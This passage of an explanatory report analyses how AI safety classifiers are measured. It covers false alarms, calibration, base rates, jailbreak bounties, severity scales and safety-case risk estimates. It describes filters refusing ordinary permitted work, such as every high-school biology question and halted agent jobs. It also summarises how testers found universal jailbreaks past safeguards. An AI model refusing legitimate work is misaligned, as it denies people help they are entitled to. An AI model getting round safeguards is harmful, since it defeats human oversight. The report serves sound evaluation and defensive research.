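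The number of checks also affects how much a filter blocks. Na ran ResponseGuard after each sentence of an answer to stop harmful answers early. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. A harmless answer has to pass every check, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If an answer has 20 sentences and each check has an independent 1.7% chance of a false alarm, the filter will interrupt it about 29% of the time. A false-positive rate measured by checking each finished answer once doesn't include this effect.

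Na chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early and warns against reading the benchmark's absolute numbers as rates for a live service. The filter would probably flag ordinary answers less often than the harmless answers in these benchmarks, many of which respond to harmful questions. Still, an operator would need a threshold far above 0.5 to use such a filter in a chat product.

### Calibration

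Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match the actual frequencies of unsafe items, and the usual measure of it is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its own verdict, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

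Here *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total number of verdicts. Suppose a classifier gives 600 verdicts with 98% confidence, and 95% of them are right. It gives another 400 with 90% confidence, and 75% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 3 and 15 points, and their weighted average is 7.8 points.

ResponseGuard's calibration error was 4.3%. Na reduced it to 1.5% with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant. This moves all scores toward or away from 50% but leaves their order unchanged, so the ROC curve stays the same. It can therefore correct overconfidence, but it can't fix a classifier that ranks harmless items above unsafe ones.

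In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found an error of 0.0875 for their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. These average gaps of about 9 and 14 percentage points are large for an operator who wants to treat the score as a probability.

Even a well-calibrated score may be badly wrong on live traffic, because calibration depends on how common unsafe items are. LLaDA-Guard, for example, converts its score to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe items are equally common. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the item is unsafe. If only one item in 10,000 is unsafe, the odds for the same item are 9 to 9,999, or about 1 to 1,100.

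An operator has to make this correction before applying the earlier rule for choosing a threshold. By that rule, if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe. A one-in-1,000 chance in live traffic corresponds to a score of about 0.91 on the balanced test set's scale, so the operator should set the threshold there. Setting it at 0.001 would block a huge amount of harmless text.

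### Ten million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 (one in 10,000) are unsafe. The table shows what four filters would do.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Unsafe exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
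| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises precision from 8% to 47%, while raising recall from 90% to 99% barely changes it. The reason is easier to see in odds:

odds that a flag is correct = (recall / false-positive rate) × (unsafe exchanges / harmless exchanges)

A filter that already catches 90% of harmful requests can't improve its precision much by catching more, because recall can't rise above 100%. It has more room to improve by lowering its false-positive rate, which can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred.

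Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter only withholds one answer, many operators would accept it, because only about one in 1,000 harmless requests is blocked. If the operator suspends the account behind each flag, it will wrongly suspend about 11 accounts for every one it suspends correctly, assuming each flag comes from a different user. An operator can use a loose threshold for blocking answers and a much stricter one for suspending accounts, or have people review the flags before it suspends anyone.

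On the same traffic, lowering the invented classifier's threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 180 more unsafe exchanges and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 50 for each extra catch. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.50 blocks about 1,500 more harmless exchanges for each extra catch, and lowering it from 0.50 to 0.20 blocks about 23,000. Of these four settings, an operator who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm should choose 0.80.

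### Offline and online precision in OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images, including those people upload to online services. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how the classifier works and how well it performs. The card has separate sections on offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of labelled images, and online evaluation, which uses images from a live service. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for a classifier of this kind, and the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

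A classifier's precision depends heavily on how common abuse is among the images it checks. Take a hypothetical image classifier with 85% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one in ten test images shows abuse, the classifier's precision is 99%. On a service where one upload in 100,000 shows abuse, its precision falls to 0.8%, even with the same recall and false-positive rate. In practice, these rates usually change too, because real uploads include kinds of harmless image that the test set may lack.

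OpenAI's online evaluation compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would find about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that an image it flagged was about twice as likely to show abuse. These estimates are consistent, because getting the same number of correct flags from 52% as many flags raises the share that are correct by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

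A comparison like this is useful because reviewers can see which tool found more abuse and which raised fewer false alarms by checking only the images flagged by either tool. It gives only relative recall, so it can't reveal abuse that both tools missed. A doubling of precision could also mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, which would require very different numbers of reviewers.

Two companies that tested the classifier early reported figures that resemble precision, but neither measures it directly. At fal, which hosts models that generate images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That figure covers only the highest-scoring images, where precision should be best, and some of the other 28% might be already known abuse images. The video company invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Banning a user may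 require more evidence than a correct flag provides, so the classifier's precision there could be well above 25%.

### Refusal and flag rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published two well-known figures for how often its Constitutional Classifiers disrupt ordinary use. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that their system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the 2026 shadow deployment, the newer system flagged 0.05% of queries over a month, a rate Cunningham and colleagues describe as significantly lower than the old one. The two figures have different denominators, so the almost eightfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of the improvement.

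The 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 figure counts queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.38% of conversations with seven or eight queries would contain a flag, so the two systems would interrupt the same share of conversations. That estimate is probably too high for the 2026 system, because someone who triggers the filter once is likely to trigger it again in the same conversation, which would concentrate the flags in fewer conversations.

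Another difference makes the newer system look worse than it is. The 2025 figure measures how much the classifiers increased refusals, so it leaves out flags on requests that the model would have refused anyway. The newer system's 0.05% includes those flags and every correct flag.

The older figure is also imprecise. A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is a net increase of 19 refusals. Even if the classifiers changed only those 19 conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. If some conversations changed in the other direction, as they can when a model writes new answers, the interval would be wider. The newer system probably interrupts fewer people, but we can't tell from these figures how many fewer.

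These systems also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's filter covered cybersecurity, a much wider range of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Its launch figure of under 5% of sessions is up to a hundred times the flag rate in the shadow deployment. Most of that difference is probably because Fable 5's filter was meant to block more and its figure counts sessions instead of queries.

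### How an average hides concentrated costs

An average rate can be low even if the filter makes a product nearly useless for some people. Suppose that 4% of sessions involve biology, chemistry or medicine, and the filter interrupts 70% of those and 1% of the rest. The average rate would be 3.8%, which is below Anthropic's launch figure.

An outside test suggests that Fable 5's interruptions were concentrated in roughly this way. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report, describes a test using 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, each one separately through Claude Code, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 received the same questions as a control and answered all 120.

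| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The filter blocked 43 questions, or 36%. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked which of three senses (taste, hearing and smell) detect chemicals. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects. If the tester had added eight more subjects with no blocks, like philosophy, the rate would have halved. The rates for each subject are more informative, though 15 questions is a small sample. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, but the true rate for similar questions could be as low as 78%. It blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but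 the true rate for that subject could be as high as 22%.

The report emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the subject it was presumably meant to target. The difference of 15 to 11 is weak evidence of a real pattern, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The filter blocked 43 requests in the four life-science and chemistry subjects and none in the other four, a difference far too large to be chance.

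The report has no named author, and the tester warns that Anthropic could change the classifier at any time without changing the model. But its main result fits both Anthropic's August statement that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and Understanding AI's experience with "What is protein?" The test probably predates the August update, so its rates for biology are likely out of date.

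The test also showed that a block could be more disruptive than a weaker answer. In this setup, Claude Code returned an error citing Anthropic's usage policy, and no other model answered instead. According to the report, one such error can halt a larger job in which several agents work together. Counting blocked questions would give a halted job the same weight as a block that only made a student rephrase a sentence.

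Another Anthropic estimate gives a rough idea of how concentrated a safeguard's effects can be. According to the launch text quoted by Willison (2026), the company expected its hidden safeguard against work on competing AI models, which it soon made visible, to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for all the interventions and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the share could be as low as 3%, which is still much more than 0.03%.

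Averages can hide misses in the same way. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in OpenAI's model card. If images labelled as showing Black children made up a tenth of the total, overall recall could still be about 85%. The researchers could identify the gap only because OpenAI published results for each group, and they note that other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards.

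An operator can check whether false alarms are concentrated in particular groups by calculating the rate for each topic, language and type of customer. It also helps to measure the share of users who were wrongly blocked at least once in a month, and how many wrongful blocks the worst-affected 1% received. An average over all requests would not have shown, for example, how often Oblakov and colleagues' Russian filter flagged harmless text typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

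### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Some harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program. Test sets of such prompts measure over-blocking, the tendency to flag harmless text because of alarming words or topics. XSTest, a well-known example, also includes unsafe prompts for contrast, because otherwise a filter that flags nothing would get a perfect score. Xin and colleagues similarly pair harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic.

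Lek and colleagues used XSTest to study how guard models reach their verdicts. They revealed a request for credit card details to four guards a little at a time, recording the probability each guard assigned to it being unsafe. They also tried versions that moved the phrase "credit card details" or gave the card a fictional owner. In the guards that predict a verdict directly, the phrase largely determined the verdict, and moving the phrase could reverse it. The estimated probability of being unsafe jumped when the alarming words appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made them harmless.

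A guard that has learned to flag a phrase can do well on a test in which only harmful prompts contain it. On real traffic, it will also flag harmless requests that contain the phrase. LLaDA-Guard instead scores how well a "safe" or "unsafe" label explains the whole text, so it should rely less on a few words. Lek and colleagues found that it over-blocked less than the guards they compared it with, though they designed it to do so.

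The failure rate on such a test isn't a false-positive rate for real traffic, because the prompts are unusually difficult. But difficult prompts can still cause most of the false alarms in that traffic. Suppose one harmless request in 500 looks harmful, and a filter flags 30% of those and 0.02% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 0.08%, and three-quarters of its false alarms come from the requests that look harmful. The operator would measure the overall rate on ordinary traffic and use the over-blocking test to identify the likely cause.

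### The safety margin

Some of Fable 5's false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into clearly harmful ones (such as building a chain of exploits), ambiguous ones (such as looking for vulnerabilities), and benign ones. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with benign requests that had a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

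Part of the argument is that a lower threshold catches more of the harmful requests that a classifier mistakenly scores too low. Anthropic also argues that the margin makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose that harmful requests typically score 0.9 and a disguise lowers their score by 0.5. The disguised requests score 0.4, so they get through a filter with a threshold of 0.5 but not one with a threshold of 0.2. With the lower threshold, the disguise would work only on requests that scored below 0.7 without it, which are less likely to be dangerous. Anthropic put the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this category.

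The benefit of a wider margin depends on how far a jailbreak can lower the score. If an attacker finds wording that takes a harmful request from 0.9 to 0.05, the wider margin doesn't help, and the filter still blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that a universal jailbreak would get past the margin and unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It hasn't published how many more attacks the wider margin stopped, or how many more harmless requests it blocked. A tester could measure both by scoring a set of attacks and a sample of ordinary requests, then comparing how many of each the classifier blocks at the old and new thresholds.

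The margin also makes it harder to say which blocks are false positives. Anthropic's classifier did what its designers intended when it blocked a school biology question. A tester would count that block as correct if they labeled items by the blocking policy, but as a mistake if they labeled them by whether the answer could do harm. The most useful report counts blocks within the margin separately, because the company can remove deliberate blocks by changing its policy but has to improve the classifier to remove accidental ones.

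Another way to block fewer harmless requests is to give trusted users a different threshold. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life-science professionals several of its models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. The base-rate formula supports this if the vetting works. If unsafe requests are a tenth as common among verified scientists as among the public, the odds that a request with a given score is unsafe are also about a tenth as high. The filter can therefore let through more of what scientists ask without accepting a greater risk per request. The programme doesn't help students who can't join it.

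## How well does a filter hold against people trying to get past it?

A person who wants a dangerous answer can reword a blocked request, try again and build on whatever works. A test with a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture this, so it usually overstates how well a filter holds against determined people, sometimes by a large margin. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's moderation service cut an automated attack's success rate by 69 percentage points, but by only 9 once the attack took the filter into account. Adaptive testing instead lets the attacker, whether a person or a program, learn from each failure.

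### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

One reason is that attackers can try more than once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. The true figures could be lower, because safeguards that detect a request in one wording often detect it in others, or higher, because people learn from refusals. The one-attempt rate is therefore useful for comparing models, but it can't predict how likely someone is to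 succeed over many attempts.

Developers may also have trained a filter on the kinds of attack in the test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that includes a test of whether models' refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". Developers are most likely to have prepared for common techniques. A good score is still useful because many people will copy a known method instead of inventing one, but it is weak evidence of protection against people who invent their own. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases.

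Replaying real people's attacks has a similar problem if the attacks were written against a different filter, because they probe that filter's weak spots and the new one may have others. After their 2024 bug bounty, Sharma and colleagues ran improved classifiers on a sample of the prompts that testers had written against the prototype. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, but the researchers cautioned that the result might not be fully representative because nobody had targeted the new system.

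An attacker may still be able to exploit a model that rarely fails on a fixed set of prompts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Those gaps are large enough to be useful to a buyer. But a rate just under 1% still means 18 failures, and an attacker who works out what those prompts have in common can write more like them.

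### What adaptive tests measure

In an adaptive test, the organiser gives testers access to the guarded system, a list of target questions and a reward for getting answers. The main results are how much effort the first success took, how many attempts per thousand succeeded, how many target questions a single method got answered, and how useful the answers were.

The effort needed to get past a filter can be measured in hours or dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, which would deter almost nobody with a serious plan. The testers could not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the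 amount they spent is only a lower limit on the cost for those two models.

Hours are harder to interpret, because the time that successful testers report leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed. In one of Anthropic's bounties, a tester who turned out to have the right idea found a serious flaw after 30 hours, but the testers as a group spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The group total is closer to the time needed from a group large enough to include someone with the right idea.

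Counting successes per thousand attempts allows comparison between tests of different sizes, but the rate depends on what testers submit. Testers made about 198,000 attempts in those 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. A script that sends thousands of hopeless variations lowers the measured rate without strengthening the filter. Cunningham and colleagues tried to count only genuine attempts by excluding people whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since some participants might have been using the access for other purposes.

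The number of questions that one method can get answered matters most for projects that need many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues present a simple model of such a project, intended only as an illustration. At each step, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure taken from their most successful tester, and otherwise gets partial information. If partial answers were useless, the attacker would get through three steps 22% of the time but ten steps only 0.6%. A filter that lets many detailed answers through could therefore still protect well against long projects, but much less against short ones. The model's weak point is that it assumes steps are independent. An attacker can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere, and a method that has worked on nine questions will probably work on the tenth.

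To measure usefulness, Anthropic compares each answer with one from an unguarded model, using the rubrics described earlier. Testing agents requires more than written answers. Oathout and colleagues recommend letting the model write and run code, as an attacker would, and having cybersecurity experts judge whether the result is dangerous. They also score the user's request separately from the model's answer, so that an alarming request with a harmless answer doesn't look like a serious failure.

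### The 2024 bug bounty

For their first large adaptive test, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

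The paper describes the effort as over 3,000 hours. The researchers' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated it from usage logs and calibrated it against participants' reported hours, which they acknowledge may have been too high.

No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful tester got answers to six questions across all their reports. The testers had some advantages over real attackers, since they knew how the system worked and, for most of the programme, could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. But half the unguarded model's detail was enough for payment, so they had little reason to improve an answer beyond that. With better incentives, they might have found stronger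 attacks.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to the deployment fault described earlier, which let the system keep sending text after the output classifier had flagged it. They didn't count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a user of the live system would still have received the text. An operator deciding whether to release the system should count such a report as a failure until the fault is fixed and the testers have tried again. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks, and recommended testing the system end to end.

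Finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,242 hours doesn't rule out that such testers would find one every 1,100 hours on average. At that constant rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. For 183 people, 1,100 hours is about six hours each, and a popular product could attract that much effort very quickly. The result is also weak evidence about a filter that people could tolerate, because the prototype was too strict to sell.

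### Four systems compared in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested later, much less intrusive systems. Testers again looked for one method that worked on many questions, this time from a set of eight. A method counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) | Real traffic refused |
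|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% |

The intervals are based on the assumption that failures follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently at a constant average rate. For the first system, the upper limit of 3.2 is the rate at which 13 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the lower limit is the rate at which 13 or more would have that chance.

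Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the last system, which they designed for production, is the most robust of the four. Its failure rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but it rests on a single failure. Suppose the two systems were in fact equally weak. Their 14 failures would then be spread at random over 893,000 attempts, 22% of which were on the production system. The probability that at most one of the 14 would fall there is

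0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

This is a one-sided p-value of about 0.15, so the counts alone don't show which system is stronger, because the test was too small. If the production system had faced 695,000 attempts and failed at the same rate, it would have had three or four failures, and the p-value would have been between about 0.01 and 0.025.

The evidence is a little better for the design that the three newer systems share, in which a classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. These systems had a total of 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design (one-sided p-value of about 0.045). This is only modest support, because grouping systems after seeing the results makes a chance pattern easier to find. The newer systems also refused less real traffic than the oldest one, so a stricter threshold probably doesn't explain their lower failure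 rates.

These calculations understate the uncertainty, because attempts by the same person are not independent and a few unusually skilled testers could account for most of the failures. The conditions also changed between tests. The four systems guarded three different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 (twice) and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions. The questions in the 2024 bounty had differed greatly in difficulty, so the new questions alone could have raised or lowered the failure rate.

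The researchers also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for methods that worked on many questions than for narrower ones, and gave testers the old questions and their scoring rubrics. These changes should have made serious failures easier to find or given testers more reason to look for them. If so, the comparison understates how much the newer systems improved.

Discovery times don't conclusively rank the systems either. Four methods got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours, while the only such method for the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. The production system's one serious failure took 30 hours, the longest time to a first such failure among the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the failure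 rate because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

Nobody in the bounty found a method that got answers to all eight questions on the production system at half the unguarded level of detail. But the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target questions, so the serious failure on that system, which got answers to at least six of the eight, was arguably universal.

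No bounty participant found a method that made the third system, which uses two exchange classifiers in sequence, answer all eight questions in near-unguarded detail. But according to a footnote that may be the paper's most important caution, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The five failures in 569,000 attempts therefore measure what the bounty participants could find with the tools and rewards they had.

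CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the January results as evidence that developers can harden defences enough to minimise attacks. The low absolute rates support this conclusion for people like the bounty's participants, since even the upper limits are about three serious failures per 100,000 attempts. CNAS doesn't expect jailbreaks to disappear, and it wants the US government to collect reports of them centrally, assess their severity and respond in proportion.

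### Anthropic's severity scale

People who report jailbreaks often disagree with developers about how serious they are. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, the organisation he leads, but contest the severity of its findings and set the timetable for fixes themselves. The scale that Anthropic began drafting after Fable 5's suspension would give both sides the same questions to answer. It covers only cybersecurity and has four axes:

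| Axis | Question | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Lowest if it adds nothing; highest if it gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | Lowest if it works on a single vulnerability; higher the more widely it works |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the method into an attack? | Higher when the model does more of the work |
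| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the method? | Lowest if a trusted reporter keeps it secret; highest if it is public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another unfixed one.

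The rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down a report, although the developer could still argue for low scores on each axis. Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the expected harm by roughly the same factor, because adding points on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the harm. However, treating a point for discoverability as equal to a point for capability gain is a guess.

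The scale measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment, so a severity score needs a date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw when it became public in December 2021, if no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity can also rise without any change to the model, for example if someone publishes a method that had been secret.

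If Anthropic was right that Amazon's bypass in June unlocked nothing that weaker public models couldn't already do, it would score CJS-0, however broad or easy it was. Anyone who suspected that the method would also unlock harder tasks would score it higher.

Other bodies are working on their own scales. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are similar to three of Anthropic's axes. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a method affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. A severity score is hard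 to interpret without knowing which scale it comes from, because a method that works on every vendor's model but produces only what a search engine would give could rank fairly high for 0DIN and at zero for Anthropic.

### The UK institute's five principles

A severity scale grades one jailbreak at a time. A developer also has to decide whether the safeguards as a whole are good enough, and the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for this:

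1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some, such as content filters, keep people who have access from getting harmful outputs. Others keep attackers from getting access at all, and a third group keeps the rest effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, including adversarial testing and tests on fixed datasets. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or review it.
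4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks after the release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute recommends showing the justification to outsiders and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The first step is important because a bypass is a failure only if the filter was required to prevent it. "Stop cyberattacks" is too vague to test, but if the requirement is "Stop a person with no hacking experience from using the model to write working exploits", testers know whom to recruit, which questions to ask and what counts as success. In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block, after the dispute over whether they had failed.

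The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this as choosing a measure and then setting a threshold on it for a given level of risk. A result such as "one serious failure in 198,000 attempts" can't justify a release until somebody connects it to the chance of harm.

### From an attacker's effort to an estimate of risk

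Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe one way to make that connection. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

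The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to get past the filter would need. Testers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer plots a curve for each tester showing how many were answered by a given time. The developer assesses account bans separately, because a tester who kept losing accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. During the main test, instead of banning testers, the system notifies them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. The amount added is based on how long a second group of testers takes to get around a ban.

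The next stage turns the extra time into risk. Let *a* be the expected number of serious attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The risk per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making every stage of the project take longer. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day to an unguarded model, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

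*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

Suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt something that takes 60 requests to a model, and anyone who completes the requests has a 10% chance of success. At two requests a day, this takes 30 days with an unfiltered model. If 40% of them would persist that long, there will be 0.8 successes a year. Now suppose finding ways around a filter adds 90 days, and only 5% would persist for 120 days. Successes fall to 0.1 a year. If there would be 0.05 successes a year without any model, the unfiltered model adds 0.75 and the filtered one adds 0.05. The filter has removed about 93% of the added risk, even though everyone who persists long enough gets past it.

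In the same example, once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, *E*(*r*) falls from 90 days to almost nothing for everyone who has it, and the added risk rises back towards 0.75.

### The assumptions that carry the estimate

The result depends heavily on how long people are willing to persist, which no test of the filter can measure. Clymer and colleagues would survey experts to estimate how this varies from person to person. In the invented example, if 15% of people rather than 5% would persist for 120 days, the guarded model adds 0.25 successes a year, five times as many as before. The developer could therefore measure the 90 days perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of five.

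The model also assumes that the AI system affects risk only through time, but a novice with money might buy a working jailbreak in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them, and by giving testers similar resources. FAR.AI found that two leading AI models could be broken for under $300, which suggests that money can matter as much as time.

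A further assumption is that the testers are on average more capable than the novices they stand in for, and at least as motivated. This is plausible for a well-paid bounty. But a novice can also use a method that an expert has posted online, and outside experts broke one of Anthropic's systems in ways that the bounty's participants hadn't. In the safety case, testing therefore continues after release, with testers free to search the internet for new methods, because a single test before release would not support the same claim.

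Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent and that novices send the guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. Real attackers would probably skip a request that the filter kept blocking and look for that information elsewhere, so the measured delay could be longer than the real one. The researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. However, a risk model so cautious that it constantly predicts disaster would burden developers and lose credibility.

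The last important assumption is that the developer can respond in time. The safety case allows one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access once the estimated risk is heading for the limit. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after release, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a month was fast enough. That result depends on invented settings, in which attackers need a long time to complete their projects. A month would be far too slow if someone could use a leaked method to do serious damage within days, perhaps through a cyberattack. They leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.

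## How many unsafe outputs still reach users?

To find out how many unsafe outputs reach users, someone has to review traffic that the filter let through. An operator can count the filter's flags from its log, but the log doesn't mark the unsafe exchanges that the filter missed.

### Why the number of blocks is a poor guide

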